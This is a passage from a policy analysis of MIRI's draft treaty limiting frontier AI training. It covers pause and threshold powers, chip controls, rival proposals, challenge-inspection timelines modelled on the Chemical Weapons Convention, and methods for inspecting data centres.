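The Director-General can also stop the Canadian run by lowering the FLOP ceiling. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the limit on unmonitored chips or the boundaries of banned research. Cutting the ceiling from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP would make the run illegal, along with every other run of that size. Canada would then have a clear duty not to permit it, because Article IV expressly forbids states from permitting runs above the ceiling.

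The new threshold lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. A majority could keep it in force under the September draft, but the November draft would require both the United States and China to agree. If either refused or did nothing, the old threshold would return. A developer whose run had become illegal could presumably start again, subject to the usual approval.

The text doesn't specify whether the Director-General could repeat the change on the thirty-first day, which would make a temporary power lasting. It is also unclear whether the United States or China could veto the change before the thirty days were up. Scher and colleagues say in their commentary that any council member can veto the technical body's quick decisions. If that applies from the first day, the change lasts the full thirty days only if neither government vetoes it, and a change aimed at an American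 company might last only a few hours.

Oddly, a change of threshold expires automatically, but a pause order lasts until the technical body considers the run safe. The draft doesn't define what would make it safe. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, identifies the same problem for agreements as a whole, saying it remains unclear which conditions should decide when the limits are relaxed. A temporary pause order could therefore become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

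### Powers over the chips

The November draft also gives the technical body powers over hardware, which don't depend on finding a particular run. Under Article VII it can limit three things:

- the speed at which chips exchange data with each other or with the rest of the data centre
- the number of operations they perform per second, or how fast they use their memory
- the precision of the numbers they work with.

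The first limit is probably the most useful. With 2025 methods, training requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does. Slow cables could therefore make large-scale training impractical while still letting a company serve its customers. A limit on operations per second would make a training run take longer, giving the technical body more time to examine it.

If the technical body can't get enough assurance by other means, the operator must switch the hardware off, and inspectors or approved devices must check that it stays off. The agency doesn't have to show that anyone broke the rules. The IAEA's Board can report a state because of the same kind of doubt, whereas the technical body could close a data centre. The United States and China could again veto the decision for their own facilities.

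Article VII also allows for chips that the Executive Council could disable remotely. The council could then stop a run without a national order, even if the host state and the company both refused. But both council members would have to agree, and the technology isn't ready. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip controls that could withstand a capable government trying to evade them, and more time would pass before enough chips had them. Until then, they expect inspectors to need continuing physical access.

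Other articles extend these powers to the chip supply chain. States have 120 days to move chips above the 16-H100 limit into declared facilities. They must give 14 days' notice before moving chips between sites, and the technical body must approve each move. Chip factories that inspectors can't monitor must stop making AI chips. The council can also cap the world's annual production of AI chips, so that no country can stockpile enough to leave the agreement and race ahead.

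### Other ways to divide the power

An earlier draft, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), gave no official the power to stop a training run. It proposed banning runs above 10^24 FLOP and regulating those from 10^21 FLOP. Each state would enforce these limits itself and report suspected dangerous development to the UN Security Council. States would promise only to negotiate in good faith about creating an agency, which would later adjust the thresholds.

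Miotti's draft would require each state to prepare an emergency plan for stopping a training run or cutting off access to a dangerous model, and to test the plan regularly. Article IV of the MIRI drafts has no such requirement. Preparing this way would help with any kind of control request, because a government that had rehearsed a shutdown would know whom to call and which legal power to use. If the rehearsal failed, other governments might learn of the problem before an emergency.

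Forethought, which researches how the world might handle very advanced AI, instead proposes that governments build artificial general intelligence together. Its paper *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) defines this as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project would follow the example of Intelsat, the international consortium that ran the first global network of communications satellites. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. To train a model above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's ceiling, a member would need the project's approval and would have to accept checks that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research.

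Under Forethought's proposal, members would vote in proportion to their investment, and the United States would have 52% of the vote. The other founders would share 15%, and the rest would go to later investors and to countries that kept the rules. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Some major decisions, including releasing a model and enforcing the agreement, would need two thirds of the vote and the support of two thirds of the founding members. Approving a large training run is not one of them. The United States could therefore approve a run by itself and block any enforcement against its own companies.

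The plan would physically limit American power by placing half of the project's computing capacity outside the United States and giving the leaders of all the founding members access to kill switches in its data centres. If one government could use a switch alone, Canada could stop a run in Texas on its own, though it could also do so by mistake or as a threat. If several governments had to agree, such misuse would be less likely, but stopping a run would take longer. Either way, stopping a run would no longer depend on the host state giving an order to a company. Forethought presents the plan as work in progress whose details are probably wrong. The plan would also do little to stop a run in China unless China joined. It invites China to join, but not as a founder, because Forethought assumes the United States would refuse.

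Law scholars Craig Martin and Michael J. Kelly have suggested a third approach. In Just Security's *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), they argue for cooperation between the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they argue that governments can constrain both the development and the deployment of advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. Constraining deployment matters because a pause in training comes too late for a dangerous model that already exists. Audits could give a Director-General better evidence, but a treaty would still have to specify who could act on it.

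Some proposals would leave the decision to pause with experts or remove it altogether. In the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, described in Existential Risk Observatory's *new ai safety treaty paper out*, a pause begins when AI safety institutes, which several governments have set up to test advanced models, find that the risks have become unacceptable. A group of more than two dozen researchers would build the pause into the hardware, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. For perhaps ten years, factories would make chips that can run existing models but can't efficiently train new ones. Nobody would have to order a stop to training on the new chips, but governments would still have to control the training chips already in use.

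According to Actualno's *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, Robert Trager of Oxford University proposes a standards body that would judge governments rather than companies. It would certify states that wrote its safety standards into law and encourage them to trade AI technology only with each other. It would need no international inspectors inside companies, and Trager thinks governments could create it in months. States could accept this much more easily than MIRI's agreement. But the body would assess a country's general system of regulation, which would not give anyone a quick way to stop a particular run.

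### How much power a Director-General should have

The best reason to give one official wide powers is that one person can act quickly. A training run may last only days or hours, and new methods can make existing limits obsolete with little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for training by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of ordinary progress. If someone published another advance of that size and a council took three months to agree on a lower threshold, developers would be free to use the advance in the meantime.

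In June 2026, a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concern about a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. An official can evidently get a fast result from a company, but the case also shows the danger of such orders. This one had a much wider effect than its wording required, and it raised questions about the evidence behind it and how anyone could review it.

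De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, distinguishes a proper process, which has published thresholds, time limits and accountability, from official discretion, which depends on relationships and often on politics. The FLOP limits in the MIRI drafts do well by this standard, since a developer can work out in advance which rules apply. The power to pause does badly, because it has a vague trigger, no time limit and no appeal in the article that creates it.

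In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball opposes a licensing body for advanced AI within the United States, partly because the industry or its opponents could pressure it. He also doubts that one body could understand such a wide range of risks. That doubt is a weaker objection to MIRI's technical body, which mostly has to measure computation and check methods against a list. The objection about pressure is stronger, because in the November draft the United States and China appoint the Director-General, pay for the regular budget and can each veto the technical body's decisions. A Director-General who wanted a second term would need both governments' support and would have good reason to avoid annoying either.

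Scher and colleagues accept that a government could misuse the system of monitored chips and tracked researchers to control its own people. They suggest narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. Their main reply is that having no agreement would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people might end up in control of a superintelligence. That supports stopping superintelligence, but it doesn't show that the Director-General needs open-ended discretion. The Director-General could be allowed to stop a run immediately but required to give reasons within a few days. The order could also expire after thirty days unless the council renewed it, as a change of threshold already does. Under the November draft, though, renewal would need American and Chinese agreement, so either government could end the pause by letting the order expire. A council that decided by majority,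 as in the September draft, would avoid this, but the two governments would be much less likely to join it.

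## How an inspection is requested, approved and timed

The Director-General can't pause a training run without knowing about it. A developer who means to break the limits won't apply for approval, and may train in a building that the host state never declared. Arms control treaties deal with hidden sites through challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, usually at another member state's request. Scher and colleagues modelled MIRI's version on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which sets deadlines in hours for most steps.

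### Making the request

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can request an inspection of any place, declared or not, in another member's territory or under its control. According to OPCW (2025), the agency's staff may not initiate an investigation, even when an allegation is credible. MIRI's drafts are less restrictive, because the Executive Council can also propose an inspection based on its own staff's analysis. That analysis would draw on governments' intelligence and on whistleblowers, to whom member states would have to offer asylum.

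A government with doubts about another member should normally ask questions first, and the host state has 10 days to answer. The government can also send its questions through the Executive Council, which passes them on within 24 hours and can have experts examine the reply. But it may also request an inspection immediately. MIRI's November 2025 draft would require the host state to acknowledge a question within 36 hours and answer it within five days. Scher and colleagues think even that may be too slow for AI.

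A request for a challenge inspection goes to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. It must specify the host state, the airport or other point of entry, the size and type of the site, and the suspected breach, and include the information behind the suspicion. The exact location can follow. A host state that sits on the council might therefore hear of the request before it learns which building is under suspicion.

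The Director-General acknowledges the request within an hour, checks that it is complete and chooses the team. No inspector may be a national of the requesting state or the host state. The requesting state can ask to send an observer. The host state may turn the observer away, but the final report will record the refusal.

### From the airport to the door

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Part X. Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* counts most deadlines from the team's arrival at the point of entry. For an undeclared site, the latest permitted times are:

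- **12 hours before arrival:** the Director-General gives the host state the request and the location.
- **Hour 12:** the host state starts recording all vehicles that leave the site.
- **Hour 24:** it accepts the perimeter that the requesting state drew, or proposes another that encloses the whole of it.
- **Hour 36:** it has brought the team to the perimeter.
- **Hour 108:** it lets the team inside.

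The inspection can then last up to 84 hours, unless the host state agrees to more. With the minimum notice, the longest possible sequence is 12 + 108 + 84 = 204 hours, or eight and a half days.

Most of the wait comes from disagreement over the perimeter. The two sides have 72 hours from the team's arrival at the site to agree on one, which, added to the earlier 36 hours, makes a wait of up to 108 hours. If they don't agree, the host state's perimeter becomes final. A host state can therefore keep inspectors outside for three days by refusing to agree. Meanwhile, the inspectors can take air and soil samples and watch the exits, but only within a 50-metre band around the outside of the perimeter.

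Inspectors can enter declared sites sooner. The team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of arrival, and for most declared facilities the briefing before entry can last no more than three hours, so inspectors can be inside within 27 hours. An AI treaty that copied these limits would give inspectors access to a declared data centre four times as fast as to an undeclared one.

The rules on exits would also need changing. Inspectors can check goods vehicles leaving a chemical site, but not people or their private cars, and a trained model is a file that may fit on a drive in someone's pocket. Both MIRI drafts let officials inspect people as well as vehicles from the moment the council calls the inspection, but that wouldn't stop anyone from sending the file out over the network.

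The team has 72 hours from its return to write a preliminary report, and the final report is due within 30 days of the end of the inspection. The Executive Council then considers whether the host state broke the treaty and whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection. If the requesting state did, the council can consider charging it some of the cost.

### Who can stop an inspection

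The chemical weapons council can stop an inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request for it, but only if three quarters of all its members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The council has 41 members, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Loses OPCW Council Seat Amid Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026), so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. Preparations for the inspection continue while the members deliberate.

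By contrast, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is not in force, allows an inspection only if 30 of the 51 members of its council vote in favour. The council has 96 hours to decide. Both MIRI drafts also require a vote in favour.

| Agreement | Votes required | Members who can prevent the inspection | Can the host state vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 31 of 41 to block | 31 | No |
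| Test-ban treaty (not in force) | 30 of 51 to approve | 22, by not voting in favour | Yes, if it is a member |
| MIRI, September 2025 | Majority of 15 to approve | 8, if the majority is of all members | Yes, if it is a member |
| MIRI, November 2025 | Both of 2 to approve | 1 | Yes, if it is the United States or China |

Many governments would rather not take sides in an accusation against a powerful country. Under the chemical weapons rule, a member that abstains helps the inspection go ahead. If the accuser and the accused both sit on the council, neither can vote, and blocking the inspection takes the votes of 31 of the other 39 members, so nine abstentions would let the inspection go ahead. Under the test-ban treaty and the MIRI drafts, abstaining usually helps the host state.

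The September draft is ambiguous about how many votes are needed. If Anyone Builds It's *Article X* requires "a majority of the Executive Council", which most naturally means eight of the 15 members, but six votes could be enough under the council's general voting rule. A host state would argue for eight.

Under the November draft, the United States and China could each veto an inspection on its own territory or an ally's. Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as their model but omit its rule excluding the host state from the vote. On a council of two, that rule would let the accusing state decide alone.

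### What separate American and Chinese checks would add

The November draft partly makes up for the veto by letting the United States and China each run a verification effort based on its own intelligence agencies. The technical body must give both governments everything it receives or produces, unfiltered. All parties also promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote monitoring, or to hide activities from them.

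Suppose China suspects that a building in Texas is an undeclared data centre, and the United States vetoes the inspection. China would still have the technical body's registers of chips, the declarations of other American data centres, any whistleblower's report and its own satellite images. It might be able to show that several thousand chips were missing from the registers and that the building used as much power as a data centre, but it could not find out what the machines inside were computing.

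The separate checks make up for the veto fairly well at declared data centres, where inspectors would have continuing access anyway. They do much less at undeclared ones, which are the reason for having challenge inspections. They could make matters worse there by giving China stronger grounds for suspicion, which a refusal would then add to. China would learn only a little from the refusal, since a government might also refuse in order to protect a military site unrelated to AI.

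The arrangement also helps only two governments. Japan could request an inspection in China, but if China vetoed it, Japan would have no right to the unfiltered data and would have to rely on its own intelligence or on what the United States chose to share.

Drafters could instead drop the vote between the two powers and give each a fixed number of inspections in the other's territory. The United States and Russia did this for nuclear weapons under New START, which expired in February 2026. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons or launchers and eight at places with only non-deployed ones. Neither needed the other's approval for a particular visit. New START inspections covered declared sites, so both governments would have to accept more if inspections extended to suspected sites. But a fixed number limits the nuisance from unfounded requests,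 which is the main legitimate purpose of a veto.

### Twenty inspections a year

Both MIRI drafts cap challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one party's territory. The council could change the cap by majority vote in the September draft and by agreement of the United States and China in the November draft. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no such cap. Instead, it relies on states' duty to avoid unfounded requests, a vote that can block an inspection, and the possibility that a state could be charged for an abusive request.

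Under the November draft, the United States and China can each veto any inspection at home, so MIRI's cap adds little protection for them. The cap matters more for other countries such as India, which would have no veto and no other assurance that the two powers wouldn't send inspectors every week.

It is hard to say whether 20 inspections a year are enough, because that depends on how well other monitoring works and how much risk of missing a violation each government will accept. If 100 buildings in a country could plausibly hide a large cluster and one did, 20 random inspections would have a 20% chance of finding it in a year. If good intelligence narrowed the list to ten buildings, 20 would be more than enough.

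Governments have disagreed over such a number before. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year as part of a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven, according to an article in War on the Rocks. Neither number came from a technical calculation. Some inspections were necessary because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each one was also an opportunity to spy. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

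An AI negotiation could end the same way, with a ban on what satellites can see and no agreement on the rest. The 1963 treaty was still useful because most of the fallout came from tests above ground. A ban covering only visible data centres might be less useful, since a hidden training run can produce the same model as a visible one.

### Would inspectors arrive in time?

The November draft rates an H100 at 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second in a 16-bit format, and the chip is about twice as fast in FP8, an 8-bit format. At 50% utilisation in FP8, 10,000 H100s perform about 9.9 × 10^18 operations a second and reach MIRI's 10^24 FLOP ceiling in the 28 hours mentioned earlier. The table shows how much this cluster could compute during each wait.

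| Wait | Time | Computation possible |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI drafts: from the council's call to access | 24 hours | 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, declared site: from notice to access | 39 hours | 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| MIRI's September draft, with 24 hours of seeking consensus first | 48 hours | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Test-ban treaty: council's decision alone | 96 hours | 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
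| Chemical Weapons Convention, undeclared site: from notice to access | 120 hours | 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 2015 Iran deal: from request to access | 24 days | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

Only MIRI's 24-hour wait is shorter than the run, by four hours. To catch the run in progress, someone would have to notice it and the council would have to call the inspection within the run's first four hours. The September draft's council would normally spend longer than that seeking consensus. The November draft sets no deadline for the two governments to decide, so its wait could be much longer than the time shown in the table.

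The Iran deal allowed up to 24 days to settle a dispute over access. If Iran and the IAEA could not agree within 14 days of a request, a commission of eight members had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran then had three days to do it. A decision needed five votes, which the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union had between them, so Iran, Russia and China together could not block it. The voting rule favored the inspectors, but the long wait was tolerable only because uranium leaves lasting traces.

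Larger runs give inspectors more time. The same 10,000 chips would need about 117 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, and even the Iran procedure would get inspectors in during the first quarter of the run. With 100,000 chips, the run would take about 12 days. The chemical weapons procedure could still get inspectors in about halfway through, but the Iran procedure would be far too slow. A treaty that banned only the largest runs could therefore use slower inspections than MIRI's, if someone noticed the run early.

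Inspectors who arrive after a training run has finished may still find evidence of it. Ten thousand H100s in the usual eight-chip servers fill 1,250 machines of about 130 kilograms each, or more than 160 tonnes in total. The host state could not easily remove that much equipment in a day while satellites watched the building, but it could delete the records of what the equipment had been doing. A late inspection could therefore often prove that a state had hidden a data centre, which both MIRI drafts forbid, but might not prove that anyone had trained an illegal model there.

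### Whose inspectors to send

An international agency supplies the inspectors for the chemical treaty, while under New START American and Russian officials inspected each other's bases. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, written at a two-day research event in April 2026, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari compared such arrangements using an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties made between 1959 and 2015.

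They found that treaties between two countries use the countries' own inspectors 95% of the time and an institution's inspectors 4.9% of the time. Treaties among many countries use an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time. They think this is because hundreds of governments can't easily coordinate visits to one another, and because a country finds it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. Institutional inspectors also use remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras, eight to nine times as often as countries' own inspectors do.

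These counts of what governments wrote into treaties suggest that MIRI's November draft is an unusual mixture. It is open to every country and has an international technical body, but two national governments approve the inspections and check the results for themselves. The counts don't show which inspectors caught more violations, and the Cold War treaties between Washington and Moscow probably account for much of the two-country pattern.

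Andersson Sundén and colleagues also found that all ten promises not to interfere with satellites and similar monitoring, and all seven bans on concealment, were in treaties between two countries. They conclude that such provisions would be new in a treaty among many countries. This conclusion is probably too strong, because Scher and colleagues point to similar language in the test-ban treaty, which is open to all states.

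Choosing the inspectors can also cause delay. Under both MIRI drafts, the host state and the requesting state must each approve the team. A host state could reject one name after another until the 24 hours ran out, and it isn't clear whether this would break the deadline. MIRI wants the agency to maintain lists of approved inspectors, which would help if governments had to raise any objections when the list was drawn up rather than after a request.

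Finding qualified people may be harder still. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies earn perhaps $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits inspectors to seven years in the job, and has begun rehiring former inspectors to keep enough expertise.

### Why nobody has requested a chemical challenge inspection

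No state requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the chemical treaty took effect, and July 2025, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Nor did any state request an investigation of alleged use, the convention's other formal procedure. The deadlines and votes described above have therefore never been tested in a real inspection, although the OPCW trains for them.

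Sudan is the obvious case since then. The United States concluded in 2025 that Sudan's army had used chemical weapons the year before, which Sudan denies. In July 2026 the United States demanded immediate and unrestricted access for inspectors, according to The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026). As a party to the convention, the United States could have made this a formal request, which Sudan would have had no right to refuse. The case was still before the council in late November, and some members were asking for clarification, according to The National's *Sudan shunned by anti-chemical weapons body amid scrutiny of army attacks* (2026).

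One likely reason is that the requesting state has to provide "all appropriate information" behind its concern, which may mean exposing a spy or a satellite's abilities. The OPCW's Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told members in November that nobody had given her staff detailed information about Sudan, and invited them to share it confidentially. Intelligence about a secret AI project would be at least as sensitive.

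An inspection that finds nothing can also leave the accuser worse off. The host state has up to five days after notice to clean up an undeclared site before inspectors get access, and can then cite the result as proof of innocence. The accuser may face a similar request in return. Sanctions are simpler for a government that already trusts its intelligence, and the United States has imposed two rounds of them on Sudan.

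Governments also have milder options. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain jointly sent a formal request for clarification on 5 March 2026, and Russia responded eight days later, according to OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). The OPCW has also sent teams to Britain, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Syria and Ukraine under other arrangements. In September, eighteen weapons experts listed three routes for Sudan: an investigation of alleged use, a technical assistance mission or a challenge inspection. The experts also warned that any mission would strain an agency already short of money, according to Al Bayan's *اتهامات «الكيماوي» تلاحق الجيش السوداني*.

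Andersson Sundén and colleagues offer another explanation, that states don't request challenge inspections against a violator with a powerful friend. The friend could not easily stop the inspection, which would take 31 votes on the council. But if the friend were Russia or China, it could veto any punishment in the UN Security Council afterwards, which makes the inspection less worth requesting. This fits Syria, which had Russian support. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested an inspection after the chemical attack on Douma on 7 April 2018. Instead, the coalition bombed suspected sites a week later.

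The explanation also fits Britain's behaviour towards Russia itself. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's November 2026 *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, the British government called Russia the gravest threat to the convention and accused it of using chemicals on the battlefield in Ukraine. It asked the OPCW to identify those responsible but did not request a challenge inspection in Russia.

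The procedure may have become harder to use because it has gone unused for so long. A request must name a point of entry, but in May 2025, 51 of the 193 member states had not designated any. Twenty had given no usable information about visas for inspectors, and 107 had not told the OPCW which radio frequencies a team could use. Governments are legally required to do all three, and presumably neglect them because they don't expect inspectors to come. Any of these omissions could delay a team by hours, and an AI inspection has little time to spare.

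The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some violations, and nobody could observe that directly. But the cases of Sudan and Syria suggest that the threat is a weak deterrent for a government that doubts anyone will request one.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose to solve this for AI with automatic triggers. A monitoring network would track electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and an anomaly would start an inspection. No government would have to face the political consequences of accusing a rival, or reveal its intelligence. The triggers would work best at sites that already supply data. A hidden cluster would have to show up in the electricity records, where it could look like a factory or an ordinary data centre. A trigger sensitive enough to catch it would produce many false alarms, which could use up the whole allowance of 20 inspections a year. Governments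 could keep some of the 20 for their own requests, or the agency's staff could check each alarm before it triggered an inspection, though every check would add a delay.

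## What inspectors could see in a data centre and what the host may withhold

A data centre looks much the same from the inside whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors have to use counts, measurements, records and conversations to work out which it is doing. Suppose they visit a declared site with 10,000 H100s in 1,250 servers. The operator says the chips only run existing models for customers, and the inspectors want to check this.

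### Counting the chips

The inspectors would probably start with the register of chips. Under MIRI's November draft, by Scher and colleagues, each state would list the location, type, number and connections of the AI chips in every cluster above the 16-H100 limit. The list would include serial numbers where these exist, and the state would update it at least every 90 days. Broken chips would stay on the list until the technical body had certified their destruction.

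Inspectors could check a random sample of 60 servers instead of opening all 1,250. If 5% of the servers didn't match the register, the sample would include at least one mismatch about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95). Seals and cameras could then keep the count valid between visits. The IAEA already collects data from more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and has over 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote.

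*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware. It rates on-site inspection as usable now and a chip registry as still needing engineering work but no fundamental research. Inspectors might not always have to travel. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes remote video tours in which an auditor directs the walk through the building, and classes them as relatively established but relatively invasive.

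If the inspectors' chip count matches the state's declaration, it shows that the declared chips are at the site, and their number limits how much the site can compute. The count can't show what the chips have been computing or whether the state has others elsewhere.

### Measuring power and network traffic

The site's electricity meter would show roughly how hard the chips are working. Ansari rates power monitoring as usable now for detecting large-scale computing, but power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy workloads, such as climate simulations. Data on network traffic and chip activity can help, and Ansari cites software that used such data to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. That result applies to cloud companies that cooperate, and an inspected state might not cooperate.

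Inspectors could also measure the current that individual chips draw. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to permitted activity (running a finished AI model or sitting idle) so that it would flag anything that looked different. Inspectors using this method wouldn't need examples of every kind of prohibited training.

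The statistical model flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training. Kimpson then ran it continuously, with an alarm that went off when the model flagged three of five consecutive stretches. This setup detected all 188 training episodes in the test, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

If 10,000 chips each produced false alarms at that rate, inspectors would get more than 1,100 an hour. But one alarm is too few to estimate a rate from. A large training run would also trigger alarms on thousands of chips at once, so inspectors could perhaps ignore isolated ones. Kimpson's test doesn't show whether they could, because it used a single chip and an AI model with only 168 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than the leading commercial models have.

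The method also depends on an honest and complete recording of permitted work. Some faulty recordings made the monitor raise almost constant alarms, which inspectors would notice, but others made it miss training and stay silent. Inspectors would therefore need to supervise the recording and occasionally run known training to check that the monitor reacts. In Kimpson's experiment, a working monitor flagged all the known training and one that had failed silently flagged 0.17%, but this test did not reveal every kind of fault.

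### Checking the declared work

The operator would also declare which jobs ran, on which chips and for how long. Cloud companies already keep much of this information for billing, and Ansari rates using it for inspections as feasible now. Inspectors can check that the declared hours are possible with the number of chips and that busy periods match the electricity meter readings. But consistent records can still be false, so inspectors would want to rerun some of the jobs.

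During training, the developer would save copies of the model at intervals and list the data used between them. An inspector could take one copy, repeat the training on the listed data and check whether the result matched the next copy. At a site that serves customers, the inspector would rerun some of the customers' questions and compare the new answers with the originals. The same computation can give slightly different results each time, so the two sides would have to agree on how close a match must be.

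*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check a data centre's traffic without showing inspectors the customers' data. Devices on the cables between the data centre and the outside world would compute a hash of the traffic. A hash is a short code calculated from data that doesn't reveal the data, but practically any change to the data would change the code. Inspectors would keep only the hashes. Later they could pick some at random, and the operator would have to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking.

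If a fraction p of the records is false, checking k of them at random finds at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however much traffic the site handles. Sampling is much worse at finding a few false records among billions. The hashes cover only what enters and leaves the building, so they don't directly show what the chips compute.

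Even if every declared job is genuine, inspectors need to know that the declared jobs account for nearly all of the chips' time. On MIRI's assumptions, even 1% of the capacity of 10,000 H100s adds up to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP over a year, three times the ceiling for a single training run. Ordinary crashes and restarts could plausibly leave a gap of that size.

The methods for re-running work are not ready. Ansari says that proving training by repeating parts of it still needs research and development, as does a related technique in which a chip itself certifies what it ran. In April, that technique did not yet work across many chips at once. Cankaya and colleagues have a design but no working device, though they expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty would most need are the least mature.

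### Interviewing staff

Interviews need no new technology. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that the Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to question a facility's staff. An engineer might explain an odd gap in the records, or contradict a colleague about the purpose of a computing job.

Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would interview researchers, and a researcher's own government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. An employee may be reluctant to admit anything in front of an official from their own government. Scher also suggests regular statements of compliance from at least five employees in different divisions, so that a cover-up would require more people to lie. Lie detector results might prompt further questions, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening.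 Interviews are therefore more useful for finding leads than for proving that no banned run took place.

### What the host may withhold

All of these checks could expose information the host state has a legitimate reason to keep secret. Arms control treaties deal with this through managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that let the host protect secrets unrelated to compliance.

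The chemical weapons rules are the usual model. The host may cover sensitive equipment and may ask inspectors to choose some rooms at random instead of visiting them all, although this could easily miss the one room that mattered. If it refuses access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern another way. These rules are in an annex, which is as legally binding as the articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis*. The host also has some control over who sees its secrets, because the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* allows only specially designated inspectors to carry out challenge inspections. National law can narrow access further, as American law does for chemical samples.

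Covering equipment would be less useful in a data centre than in a chemical plant. A chemical inspector can usually do without seeing a computer, but for an AI inspector the computers are the evidence. An AI treaty would have to let inspectors test the machines while protecting the information on them, perhaps along these lines:

| Secret | What inspectors need to know | What the host could withhold | Alternative proof |
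|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights (a trained model's parameters) | Whether the model is an existing, permitted one | The weights themselves | A hash that matches one recorded before the treaty |
| Training code | Whether the methods are permitted | Details unrelated to the rules | Automated review that reports only possible violations |
| Customer data | Whether the chips really served customers | The questions and answers | Re-running a random sample in a secure facility |
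| Military work | Whether it includes banned training | Its purpose, data and results | Power and network measurements, or slow connections between chips |

A matching hash would show that the operator still has the permitted model, but inspectors would need to rerun some of the work to confirm that the chips were using it. Scher suggests that an AI system could search all the code a company writes and report only possible breaches to inspectors. Inspectors would have to make sure that the review happened every time, that the reviewing AI was competent, and that nobody could manipulate it.

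Under MIRI's draft, inspectors at a monitored training run may not remove data or storage devices from the building. After a challenge inspection, they may pass on only what is relevant to the agreement. But the technical body can ask for a copy of a half-trained model and must share it, so a French company's model could end up in Washington and Beijing even though no inspector had removed it from the building. Keeping the copies at the data centre and letting the technical body test them there would be safer.

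For sites important to national security, the draft allows foreign inspectors less physical access and relies more on automated checks. This would make the treaty easier for armed forces to accept, but the automated methods are mostly the ones that Ansari considers immature. Military data centres, which rival governments would probably worry about most, would therefore get the least proven checks. If military and commercial work shared the same chips, the host could restrict access to the whole building. A treaty could require states to separate the two so that inspectors had fuller access to the commercial part, but they would still need some way to check the military part.

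### Why access can make an agreement harder

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle to limiting arms is a conflict between transparency and security. Monitoring must be likely enough to detect cheating, but must not reveal so much that the other side gains a large military advantage. An inspection that confirms a base has no banned weapons may also show how best to attack it.

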